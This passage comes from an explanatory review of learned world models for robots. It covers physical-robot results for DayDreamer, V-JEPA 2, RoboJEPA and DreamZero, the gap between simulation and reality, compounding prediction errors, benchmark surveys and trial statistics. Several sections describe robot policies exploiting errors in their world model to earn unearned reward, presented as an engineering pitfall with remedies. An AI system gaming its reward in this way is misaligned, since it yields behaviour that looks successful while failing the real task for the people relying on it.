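| | All 36 trials | 18 facing the wall | 18 facing the room | Collisions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
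| With information gain | 75% | 78% | 72% | 0.81 |
| Without information gain | 53% | 28% | 78% | 1.00 |
| FlowNav | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.31 |
| NoMaD | 8% | 6% | 11% | 2.86 |

The first two rows provide the strongest evidence so far that information gain helps a physical robot, because the two versions differ only in their objective. When the robot started facing the wall, it succeeded in 14 of 18 trials with information gain and 5 without it. In one case the researchers show, the robot with information gain turned to see more of the room, while the other stayed almost where it was. When the robot faced the room and could tell where it was, information gain did not help. The robot succeeded in 13 trials with it and 14 without it, and collided more often with it (0.83 times per trial against 0.33).

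The comparison with NoMaD and FlowNav is less clear. The active inference robot learned in the test room, while the other two systems had trained elsewhere. But Yokozawa and colleagues gave those two maps made from expert drives along the route for every case, and the active inference robot had no such maps.

The researchers set in advance how the robot would shift from exploring to reaching the goal, so the study did not show that it could balance the two by itself. In theory, expected free energy makes such a schedule unnecessary. The weight on the goal starts at about 0.09, reaches 1.54 at the tenth decision and levels off near 3, regardless of what the robot has learned. Even a robot that knew where it was from the start would have spent its first decisions looking around, which may explain the extra collisions.

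The estimate of information gain was also imprecise. For the same turn on the spot, it averaged 13.3 when the robot started from an ambiguous view and 12.5 when it started from a distinctive one. The ambiguous view should score higher, but the difference is small for a quantity meant to indicate whether the robot is lost. The researchers suggest that a better world model would make the estimate more accurate and reduce the need for a timetable.

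Overall success fell from 75% to 64% when the world model had no slow and fast levels, and to 36% when a simpler policy proposed the movements. When the cross-entropy method searched for movements from scratch, the robot failed all nine trials, even though they were the easier kind. Each decision took about five seconds of computing for 3.2 seconds of driving.

Earlier active inference robots had also navigated real spaces, but Yokozawa and colleagues say most of that work used simplified tasks or treated exploration and goal-seeking separately. They tested their own robot in a single room, where it succeeded in 69% of 36 trials with random starting points and goals. When they added stools it had not seen in training, some in new colours, it succeeded in only 6 of 16 trials and collided about twice as often. Both its predictions and its measure of distance to the goal depended on the room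 looking as it had during the 100 minutes of driving used for training.

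## What have learned world models done on real robots?

Learned world models have helped a four-legged robot learn to walk in about an hour, and have let robot arms move objects in laboratories that their training data did not cover. In 2026, a robot that predicts video and actions together got about twice as far through its tasks as robots running vision-language-action models trained on the same recordings. The walking robot practised inside its world model and then acted on the policy it had learned. The robot arms used theirs to compare possible actions before each movement, and the 2026 robot generated its actions along with a video of the outcome. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes systems that make predictions only during training. The walking robot's success is evidence that its model was good enough to practise in, but not that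 the robot could plan with it.

### Four robots without a simulator

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained the Dreamer agent directly on four robots, using the same settings for each and no simulator or demonstrations. While a robot moved, one process stored its experience and another used that experience to train the world model. The second process also trained the policy on experience the model predicted, so the robot did not have to stop to learn.

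The four-legged robot, a Unitree A1 with 12 motors, started on its back. Its reward had one part for being upright, three for holding its hips, shoulders and knees in a standing pose, and one for moving forward. Each part counted only when the earlier ones were at least 70% satisfied. The robot rolled onto its feet within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour, or roughly 72,000 commands at 20 a second. The researchers then started knocking it over with a large pole. Within ten more minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get back on its feet after hard ones.

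The table compares Dreamer with model-free methods, which learn a policy without a world model.

| Robot | Task | Training time | Dreamer | Model-free methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree A1 | Roll over, stand and walk | 1 hour | Walked | Soft Actor-Critic only rolled over |
| UR5 arm | Move three balls between two bins | 8 hours | 2.5 objects a minute | Rainbow and PPO dropped balls back in the same bin |
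| XArm | Move a soft object between two bins | 10 hours | 3.1 objects a minute | Rainbow did the same |
| Sphero Ollie, on wheels | Drive to a fixed place | 2 hours | Average distance 0.15 of the area's size | DrQ-v2 did about as well |

Both arms earned 1 point for grasping an object, lost 1 for releasing it in the same bin and earned 10 for releasing it in the other bin. Rainbow and PPO, two standard model-free methods, never got past grasping an object and releasing it in the same bin. Wu and colleagues suspect that these methods needed more experience than they could collect on a real arm. Dreamer came close to the speed of people controlling the UR5 with a joystick. The wheeled robot received a reward at every step for being near its goal, and there the world model gave no clear advantage.

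The A1 results come from a single training run, and they do not show that a robot needs a world model to learn to walk this quickly. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) cites a 2023 demonstration by Kostrikov, Smith and Levine in which a quadruped learned to walk in 20 minutes with model-free reinforcement learning.

The researchers trained the XArm near large windows after sunset. At sunrise, strong shadows fell across the scene and the robot's performance collapsed. After about five hours of further training, it recovered and then did better than before. That was faster than training from scratch, but a working robot could seldom take five hours to adapt to a change in lighting. Wu and colleagues also note that many hours of learning wear out the hardware.

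### Walking policies from a learned simulator

Two later studies of walking used training data from simulators. The world model served as a learned copy of the simulator in which a policy could be trained.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, trained a network to predict a robot's next sensor readings from its last 32 readings and actions, which cover 0.64 seconds. During training, the network predicts eight steps ahead and uses its own predictions as input, so it learns to handle its own errors. It also learns to predict privileged information, such as which parts of the robot are touching something. The researchers then used PPO to train a policy on rollouts of more than a hundred steps predicted by the network.

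Long rollouts are risky because errors accumulate, and a policy can learn to exploit those errors. For example, it might find a way of stepping that earns reward only because the network models friction incorrectly. The policies nevertheless worked without further training on two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Li and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minimal.

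The hardware results suggest that the network approximated the simulator well enough to replace it for training. They are weaker evidence that the network learned anything about real robots that the simulator had missed, because it was trained on simulated data. Li and colleagues want robots to keep learning from their own experience after deployment, which a learned model would allow, unlike a fixed simulator. Testing this would require updating the model with data from the physical robot.

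*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* gives another reason to train a network to imitate a simulator. Slightly longer legs change a robot's physics only slightly, but they may greatly change the best way to walk. A network that predicts the physics should therefore adapt to an unfamiliar body more easily than one that chooses the movements. The researchers, from McGill University, Mila, ETH Zurich and the Université de Montréal, gave a Dreamer-like model a short description of each robot's body, such as its leg-segment lengths, mass and motor strength. They trained the model on seven simulated quadrupeds, trained a policy inside it, and tested the policy on an eighth.

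The main comparison was with a model-free policy that received the same description. Both methods learned to control the training robots about equally well, but the model-free policy needed about twice as many steps to learn. On robots left out of training, the model-free policy did much worse. The table gives the average number of steps each policy lasted in simulation, out of a possible 1,000. The specialist is a policy trained on the test robot itself.

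| Robot left out of training | With world model | Model-free | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal D | 949 | 530 | 981 |
| Unitree Go1 | 974 | 602 | 996 |
| Unitree B2 | 925 | 337 | 961 |

The team then ran the same policies on a physical ANYmal D and Go1, with ten 60-second trials on each. Neither robot fell. Their errors in following speed and turning commands were 7 to 13% larger than the specialist's. The team did not test the model-free policy on hardware, so the evidence that the world model generalises better comes from simulation. The hardware test shows that the policies still work on real motors, at least for robots walking on flat ground without cameras.

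In both studies, the robot ran a policy that had already been trained, while Wu and colleagues' robots ran policies that were still being trained in the background. None of the robots searched over possible actions while moving.

### Planning towards a picture

V-JEPA 2 has no policy, so an arm that uses it plans every movement by predicting the results of possible actions. Meta's researchers trained its vision network on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video from DROID, a public collection of recordings of people steering Franka arms. The recordings included failures, and the researchers trained the predictor without labels for which task a person was attempting or whether it succeeded.

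The researchers tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. It used a single low-resolution camera and had no training data from either laboratory. The researchers compared it with Octo, a robot policy trained on over a million recorded trajectories and then on all of DROID. Both systems received images of the goal. The table gives the average success rates across the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

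| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The arm did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, even though both tasks require grasping. This is probably because it had more help with picking and placing. For that task, the researchers supplied three pictures, showing the gripper on the object, the object near its destination and the object in place. The arm switched to the next picture after a set number of steps. For grasping, they supplied only one picture.

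The researchers also replaced V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a video generator they had trained further on DROID to predict the results of actions. They planned one action ahead with each model, using the cross-entropy method on one graphics processor. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action to make 8,000 predictions, while Cosmos took four minutes to make 800, about 150 times as long per prediction. An 18-step pick-and-place would therefore take nearly five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and over an hour with Cosmos. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place.

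Octo and V-JEPA 2 differ in their vision networks as well as in whether they plan, so the results do not show how much of the benefit comes from planning and how much from training on a million hours of video. Comparing V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos is a better test of predicting embeddings against predicting images, but Cosmos, which is much slower, also searched a tenth as much.

*V-JEPA 2* describes three limits. The model has to infer from the picture which way each command will move the arm, even though the robot's base is often out of view, so the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Over longer predictions, errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially, so the arm needed pictures of intermediate steps. The goal also has to be given as a photograph of the finished job, when people would usually rather give a robot an instruction.

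### Scaling up the planner

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, dropped the intermediate pictures and built much larger predictors, with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the predictors on 6,692 hours of recordings with actions from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error on new scenes fell as training compute increased, and a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the error of the two largest.

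In simulated kitchens, models with lower prediction error were also better at reaching a target, but the link was weak when an appliance stood in the way. It became strong only after training on rollouts of ten steps instead of two. Open-loop tests can therefore predict closed-loop success, provided that the model was trained on predictions about as long as the task needs.

On a physical Franka arm with two cameras, success rates generally rose with model size. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. The table gives success rates for the two largest models and for two vision-language-action models from the company Physical Intelligence.

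| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |

Zholus and colleagues present the last two rows as a reference, not a matched baseline, because those models had a different kind of goal and different training. π0.5 failed at lifting, although it could pick an object up and put it elsewhere in half its attempts. They suggest that it failed because the word "lift" is rare in DROID, which consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks. A planner that gets its goal as a picture avoids this problem because it doesn't have to interpret the word.

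Picking and placing is still hard for the planner when it has only the final picture. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 65 to 80% for V-JEPA 2 with three pictures. The objects and set-ups differed, but the gap suggests that the extra pictures supplied a good part of the plan. Planning several steps ahead still takes several seconds, even on a cluster of graphics processors.

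### Predicting the video and the action together

A robot can avoid this search if its model generates the movement as well as the outcome, as DreamZero does. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes this design and three others. One infers actions from a finished video, another passes a video network's internal features to an action network, and the third uses video prediction only during training.

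*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* describes NVIDIA's tests of DreamZero, the largest matched comparison on physical robots among these studies. The team recorded about 500 hours of people steering an AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, in 22 homes, shops, restaurants and offices. They avoided repetition, and recordings averaged 4.4 minutes and about 42 small tasks. They also trained a separate version on the DROID dataset for a Franka arm.

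The team compared DreamZero with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. They tested two versions of each, one with no earlier robot training, like DreamZero, and one pretrained on thousands of hours of data from many robots. For the AgiBot tests, the team trained all the models on the same 500 hours of data, with the same batch size and number of training steps.

Each model attempted ten tasks that appeared in its training data, such as stacking bowls and folding shirts, and ten that did not, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. It tried each task eight times, spread over four robots, in places and with objects absent from the training data. The table gives average task progress, which counts partial completion.

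| Test | DreamZero | Best rival with earlier robot training | Rivals without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% | Near 0% |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% | Under 1% |
| Franka, new tasks | 49% | 33% | Not tested |

Progress is a more lenient measure than success. On the Franka's new tasks, DreamZero completed 22.5% of attempts, GR00T 12.5% and π0.5 7.5%, or nine, five and three successes out of 40 attempts each. The AgiBot scores are better evidence because they come from 80 attempts per model in each row and the gaps are larger.

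The near-zero scores also partly reflect the training data. Vision-language-action models usually learn from many repetitions of the same task, which the NVIDIA team deliberately avoided. In a smaller test on easy pick-and-place tasks, DreamZero scored 50% after varied training and 33% after repetitive training. Vision-language-action models as large as DreamZero still scored zero on the varied data. When the team later trained every model for many hours on one task, DreamZero was clearly better at packing fruit but only about equal to the best rivals at folding shirts and clearing tables. Its advantage therefore seems to be in learning from varied experience, and it shrinks when many demonstrations of one task are available.

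A world action model can also learn from video without any record of the actions. DreamZero's progress on nine of the new tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4% when its training included 20 minutes of video of another two-armed robot doing them. It rose to 54.3% when the added video was instead 12 minutes filmed from a person's point of view. The standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so these gains are promising but uncertain.

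Most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video, and the robot carried out the movement the video showed. Fujii and Murata's arm failed similarly when it made the motion of placing a ball that was there only in its model's prediction. DreamZero does not generate several futures and choose the best, so it has no alternative when its prediction is wrong. Its success is evidence that video prediction is a good basis for a policy, but it shows little about planning.

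Speed was a serious obstacle for DreamZero. On one processor, an early version needed 5.7 seconds to generate 1.6 seconds of movement. The team cut this to 0.15 seconds by using two GB200 chips, reusing earlier calculations and training the model to remove noise in one pass instead of several. The model now updates its actions about seven times a second, and the robot keeps moving while it computes. Some vision-language-action models manage over 20 updates a second on consumer hardware. The fast version scored 74% at clearing a table, compared with 83% for a version that takes four passes and 0.35 seconds. DreamZero's memory also holds only about six seconds of video, and the model has difficulty with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

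There is less evidence from real robots for other 2026 systems of this type. The model in *Action Images* moved a real xArm among unfamiliar objects, but its developers have not yet built it into a closed-loop controller. NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* presents PsiBorg, a single model that acts as a policy, simulates outcomes and evaluates progress. Its project page has videos of the robot at work but no success rates or baseline.

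### Does the robot need to predict while it acts?

DreamZero beat its rivals while using prediction during both training and operation, so its results don't show which of the two mattered. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that testing the effect of prediction during training requires retraining the model without it, while testing its effect at run time requires skipping prediction without changing the model's learned parameters.

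*Fast-WAM* (2026) compares versions of one system to separate these effects. The version called Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training but chooses actions without predicting future video when running. According to *Physical AI*, when a real robot folded towels, the version that predicted future video and inferred its actions from it succeeded most often among these versions, while the version that went straight to actions finished faster. π0.5, a vision-language-action model with earlier robot training, beat both. The survey describes the real-world evidence for skipping prediction as still limited.

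In *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026), researchers trained an existing vision-language-action model to predict future video while adapting it to new tasks, then discarded the predictor. The success rate was higher on four real-world tasks than without video prediction, with training and test conditions otherwise matched. Since the finished robot predicts no video, the gain came from what the network learned in training. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) relays an explanation of why this might help. Such models learn about objects and language from images and text, but their only training signal about physics is the robot's actions, and predicting video adds a second.

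A robot can also learn things other than physics from video. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) adds a latent world model to a vision-language-action model and trains the system partly on videos of people. In ten attempts to pick up a banana with a Franka arm, the system succeeded about as often as π0.5, roughly half the time. After a failed grasp, π0.5 did not try again, whereas VLA-JEPA opened its gripper at once and made another attempt. The researchers attribute the retries to the human videos, in which people often grasp a second time, because the robot demonstrations contained no retries. They argue that a robot needs no extra knowledge of physical dynamics to try again, only to know when to do so.

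## Why do simulated results not carry over to robots, and how is the gap measured?

A simulator score carries over to a robot only if the simulator's simplifications don't affect the task, and when a robot handles objects, they usually do. *ManipArena* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests on physical robots, attributes the gap to noisy perception, complex contact, delays and hardware limits. Resets and privileged information widen it. In learned world models, errors can also grow with every predicted step, and a policy trained inside such a model can learn to exploit them.

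### From the simulator to the table

A grip that works in simulation can fail on a robot if the simulator has the wrong friction coefficient. Two fingers that each press with force N can hold up a weight of at most 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A 200-gram lid weighs 1.96 newtons, so each finger has to press with at least 1.96 newtons if μ is 0.5, and with 3.27 if it is 0.3. A policy that learned to press with 2.5 newtons in a simulator with μ set to 0.5 will drop the lid if its real μ is 0.3. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world models for manipulation, note that contact, friction and material properties are hard to identify from vision alone. Errors of a few millimetres during contact can also make a grasp fail.

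Simulated sensors can be exact, but a real camera mounted one degree off misplaces an object 80 centimetres away by 1.4 centimetres. The error is the same in every frame, so the robot cannot average it away as it could random noise.

Delay does no harm in the usual simulation loop, because the scene stands still while the agent computes. A real arm moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 3 centimetres in the 0.15 seconds that the fastest version of DreamZero takes to generate its next movement. A controller working from old readings also overshoots, because it keeps correcting errors that are already gone.

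Changes in appearance can be just as damaging, even with the physics unchanged. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, tests policies trained on clean scenes on the same tasks in clean and randomised scenes. *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* reports that the success rate of π0.5 falls from 70.7% in clean scenes to 46.0% in randomised ones, and that of Fast-WAM from 77.8% to 1.9%. Clean-scene results can even favour a design that does worse in randomised scenes. *La-JEPA* (2026) compares two kinds of image features for a robot policy. One scored higher in clean scenes, by 63.9% to 61.1%, but only 1.3% in randomised scenes, where the other scored 15.0%.

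Resets also differ between simulation and the real world. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring a real environment takes physical action, and that a ball someone puts back never lands in quite the same place. A ball that rolls off the table also stays on the floor until a person or robot picks it up.

Better physics in the simulator would not remove the effect of privileged information, because an agent with that information has less of the problem to solve. In the simulated apartment, the known object positions and the snapping gripper both removed part of the problem.

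### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single failure ruins the attempt. If each step works 99.9% of the time in simulation, the simulated success rate is 90%. If each step works 99% of the time on the real robot, its success rate is 37%. The robot could therefore lose more than half of its successes, even though a test of single steps would barely detect the drop in reliability.

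In a learned model, errors can grow faster, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Say that each step adds 1 millimetre of error and multiplies the error already there by a:

e_{t+1} = a·e_t + 1

After 50 steps, the error is 50 millimetres if a is 1 and 209 millimetres if a is 1.05. If a is 0.9, the error always stays below 10 millimetres. The value of a depends on the situation. It is below 1 for a ball dropped into a dish, which ends up at the bottom from almost any starting point, and above 1 for a ball balanced on the rim, which can fall either way.

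*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, July 2026), a study from the company GigaAI and Tsinghua University, measured this drift over 40 seconds of generated robot video. It used PSNR, which measures how closely the pixels match the real recording. A 10-point drop means ten times the squared error. The video generator SVD fell from 14.1 in the first eight seconds to 6.9 in the last eight, roughly a fivefold increase in squared error. Another generator, Wan 2.1, fell from 14.5 to 13.4. With an added memory that always keeps the first frame, Wan 2.1 fell from 19.8 to 17.4. Even with this memory, the overall look of its frames, which Ma and colleagues scored separately, was three times as far from that of real frames at the end as at the start.

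V-JEPA 2 and DreamZero limit this drift by taking new camera images between plans. A policy trained entirely inside a world model gets no such correction until the rollout ends.

### How a policy comes to exploit its model

Even random errors in a model's scores become a bias when a planner picks the action sequence with the highest score, because it tends to pick one that the model has overestimated. The more sequences it compares, the larger the overestimate. Suppose all the sequences are equally good in reality, and the model's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be too high by 15 points on average if the planner compares 10 sequences, 25 points if it compares 100, and 32 points if it compares 1,000.

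Training a policy inside a world model can lead it into situations that the model's training data never covered, where the model's errors are likely to be largest. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that when a robot's actions led to a failed grasp, the baseline world models often generated a video of a completed one. If the reward depended on such videos, a policy could exploit this error, and training would not push it to improve a careless grasp. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them.

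Engineers can reduce the damage by restricting the search. Dreamer 4 does this by penalising departures from recorded behaviour. Another method is to choose among a few proposals from a trained policy. In the simulated tests of *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a vision-language-action model proposed eight movements and a world model picked one. Success across 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. On seven tasks with room for improvement, the world model achieved 82% of the gain from scoring the proposals with the simulator itself. On new objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without the world model because none of the proposals was any good.

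### Three remedies

A designer who cannot find the right value of the friction coefficient μ can train the policy on many values. Randomised simulators draw new values for friction, masses, delays, colours and lighting in each episode, so the real table is one more variation if its properties fall within the sampled ranges. This training makes the policy cautious. If μ can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and the policy cannot infer its value, it has to press every lid with at least 3.27 newtons, which is more than most lids need.

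In 2018, OpenAI measured the effect of randomisation on a robot hand that turned a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 in a row. Over ten trials on the physical hand, the policy trained with full randomisation reached a median of 13 positions. The median was 2 when physical properties such as friction and mass were not randomised, and 0 with no randomisation. In simulation, the fully randomised policy reached a median of 50, so randomisation made the policy usable on the physical hand but did not close the gap.

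The second remedy is calibration, in which engineers adjust a simulator or a world model until it matches real recordings. ManipArena builds its simulated scenes from 3D scans of its real test scenes. *Physical Canvas* (2026) compared a learned world model of vision and touch with a version also trained on the state of the scene. It ran three kinds of policy on four tasks, in batches of 20 scenes. The average correlation between success rates in the model and on the physical robot was 0.60 for the first version and 0.89 for the second. The gain was large for tasks with a test tube and with blocks, but minimal for a Rubik's cube, where the first version had little room to improve.

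The third approach, joint training, mixes real recordings of the robot with simulated data, other robots' recordings or ordinary video. DreamZero's improvement after a few minutes of extra video is an example on a real robot. Ma and colleagues tested mixtures for a video model and concluded that adding general videos of physical events gave the best overall result, raising the average of seven quality measures by 0.049. Nearly all of that gain came from photometric consistency, a measure of how steady the textures in a video stay, which their own analysis found misleading because a frozen video scores well on it. The average of the other six measures fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612. Adding recordings from AgiBot robots lowered it further, to 0.589, and the accuracy of the arm's path dropped from 0.257 to 0.148. Extra data can evidently make a model worse at following the actions of the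 robot it represents.

### A survey of 160 benchmarks

*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, September 2026) surveys 160 benchmarks released since 2017 and concludes that one cannot yet tell whether robots do better with a world model than without one. Of these benchmarks, 113 score task success in a closed loop, 43 score predictions without acting on them, and only 4 turn predictions into actions and score the result. None of those 4 reports, ability by ability, how a world model compares with a direct policy on the same tasks. Across all 160, 11 benchmarks explicitly compare the two, 11 do so partially, and the other 138 accept any model and make no such comparison.

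Even 11 seems too high. The survey's definition requires a benchmark to run both a vision-language-action model and a world model under one protocol. The survey lists seven that qualify, but six of them appeared between 2019 and 2022, before Google's RT-2 brought the term "vision-language-action model" into use in 2023. Five of the seven only score predictions or answers. CoPhy (2019), for example, tests whether a model can predict how a scene would have turned out if its starting conditions had been different, and no robot acts on the prediction.

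Jena and colleagues propose running a direct policy and a predicting policy in the same closed loop and reporting the difference between them for each ability. They expect prediction to help most with hidden objects and long tasks. Fujii and Murata's pot could be used for this test if the robot had to fetch a ball it had seen someone put inside.

The survey covers benchmarks, so it leaves out comparisons within individual papers, a few of which used physical robots. In the largest, by NVIDIA, DreamZero made about twice as much progress as the best direct policy. *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* reports a more tightly controlled comparison, in which π0.5 succeeded in 61.25% of 80 physical trials with video prediction during training only, and in 42.5% without it.

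*La-JEPA* reports the same kind of comparison in simulation, with 5,000 episodes for each policy and type of scene. A policy that also learned to predict future image features succeeded in 80.2% of clean scenes and 39.0% of randomised ones, compared with 73.1% and 35.3% for a policy trained on actions alone. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that, in simulation, world action models often moved the target object further towards the goal and disturbed other objects less than direct policies did. The study compares published models that differ in many ways, and describes its evidence as associative, not causal.

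Public rankings don't settle the matter either. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks, try two policies without knowing which is which, and record which did better. In June 2026, The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reported that a model from Spirit AI had taken first place, with Nvidia's Cosmos 3 policy second at 1,881 points and DreamZero third at 1,763. Spirit's model is a direct policy, and the other two are world action models. But *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that some volunteer teams were leaving their assigned evaluations unfinished. The site now marks policies with few trials, and confidence in Spirit's position was low.

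On RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA, the best vision-language-action model succeeds in 49.2% of attempts and the best world action model in 46.2%. The leading entry, an "agentic" system in which a language model operates the robot, succeeds in 86.0%. DreamZero does slightly worse than π0.5 (25.7% versus 28.0%), although it did better in NVIDIA's own physical tests. These systems differ in size, sensors and training data, so the ranking can help someone choose a robot policy, but it cannot isolate the effect of prediction.

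### How many trials are enough?

A success rate from a few trials is only an estimate of the rate that many trials would give. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate 95 times in 100. For an observed rate p in n trials, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 9 successes in 12 trials, p is 0.75 and z²/n is 0.320. The centre of the 95% Wilson interval is (0.75 + 0.160)/1.320, or 0.689, and the margin is 0.293/1.320, or 0.222. The interval therefore runs from 47% to 91%, so the robot might fail about half the time or only about one time in ten.

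| Result on a physical robot | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference arm, opening the lid | 9 of 12 | 75% | 47–91% |
| Active inference arm, all trials | 116 of 164 | 71% | 63–77% |
| Diffusion policy, the same trials | 40 of 164 | 24% | 18–31% |
| Wheeled robot facing the wall, with information gain | 14 of 18 | 78% | 55–91% |
| The same robot without information gain | 5 of 18 | 28% | 12–51% |
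| π0.5 trained with video prediction | 49 of 80 | 61% | 50–71% |
| π0.5 trained without it | 34 of 80 | 43% | 32–53% |

The arm's lead over the diffusion policy is far too large to be due to chance. The wheeled robot's benefit from information gain probably is too, although the formula assumes independent trials and those 18 trials were nine situations run twice each. The gain from video prediction is less certain, at 18.75 points with an interval from roughly 3 to 33. None of the intervals account for errors that affect every trial alike, such as a poorly tuned competing method or a table that makes the task unusually easy.

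Detecting small differences between policies takes many trials. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a policy that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 75% of the time, at the usual significance level, researchers need about 1,250 trials of each, or 2,500 in all. Ma and colleagues cite a figure from the team that developed OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, of 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. Simulators can run that many trials without anyone resetting a table, which is why *La-JEPA* could measure a difference of a few percentage points.

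### World models as evaluators

Researchers have begun to estimate a policy's real success rate inside a world model. The model receives a real first image, the policy picks an action, and the model generates the images that would follow. The policy then responds to those images, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. A person or a vision-language model watches the resulting video and decides whether the robot succeeded. A physics simulator could give the positions of objects directly, but *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of 163 world-model papers offer a way to query the state of objects while the model runs.

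To measure agreement, researchers compare predicted and real success rates across several policies. The Pearson correlation r is 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman rank correlation ρ uses only the order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. With three policies, swapping the top two lowers ρ from 1 to 0.5. With six, the same swap gives 0.94. A third measure, the mean maximum rank violation, averages the largest real gap that the model puts in the wrong order for each policy, so it forgives confusion between near-equals.

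None of these measures requires the predicted rates to be correct. If three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time and the model predicts 50%, 70% and 90%, both correlations are perfect. An engineer could use this model to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy is good enough to use. *DreamTrue* reports this type of error. A line fitted to its baseline model's predictions puts a policy with a true rate of 10% at about 18%, and one with a true rate of 80% at 82%, so the model overestimates weak policies most. Extra training on the outcomes of alternative actions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models with a real robot and found that both made tasks look easier than they were, though it had only five real attempts per task and policy.

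The highest correlations come from comparisons with RoboArena. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* tested eight policies over 4,188 generated attempts and reports an r of 0.989 and a ρ of 0.970 with the real-robot ranking. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an r of 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 sessions. In that test the world model received the policy's actions along with the first image, so it did not have to generate images realistic enough for the policy to choose those actions, as a complete substitute for the robot would. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its model on a robot's unsupervised play and found an r of 0.877, with 20 real trials for each policy. The lower correlation may be partly due to the real trials, since 20 attempts leave a wide confidence interval.

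A high correlation is also easier to reach when the policies differ greatly. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies on 17 tasks inside five world models. When the models generated video in only two steps to save time, some ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order.

Ma and colleagues asked which properties make a world model a good evaluator. They chained 324,000 short generated video segments, submitted by more than 100 teams in a public competition, into complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments. Annotators scored each episode from 0 to 3, giving 2 or 3 only if it ended as the real attempt had. Across the submitted models, this score correlated most strongly with whether objects kept their identity (0.88) and whether the perspective stayed plausible (0.86). Its correlation with background steadiness was −0.45, because a model can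 keep the background perfectly steady by ignoring every action. These figures relate video quality to the annotators' scores, whereas Ma and colleagues name the correlation between predicted and real success rates as the real target.

They also found that the accuracy of the generated path depends on how the model receives the robot's actions. Drawing the arm's planned path as an image aligned with the video raised accuracy from 0.158, with no action input, to 0.353. Supplying the actions through the network's attention layers raised it only to 0.162. Their model, GigaWorld-1, combines aligned action images with the long memory, and they report that it beats strong baselines by 14.9% on their main measure of alignment.

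World models predict how often a policy fails better than they predict how it fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared world models with a physics simulator on five policies. The best model's correlation with the simulator was 0.597 for success rates, 0.456 for failures of planning and 0.348 for failures of execution, such as a fumbled grasp. Engineers repairing a policy need to know how it fails, as does anyone deciding whether a robot is safe around people. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

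## What can simulated and robotic agents show about cognition?

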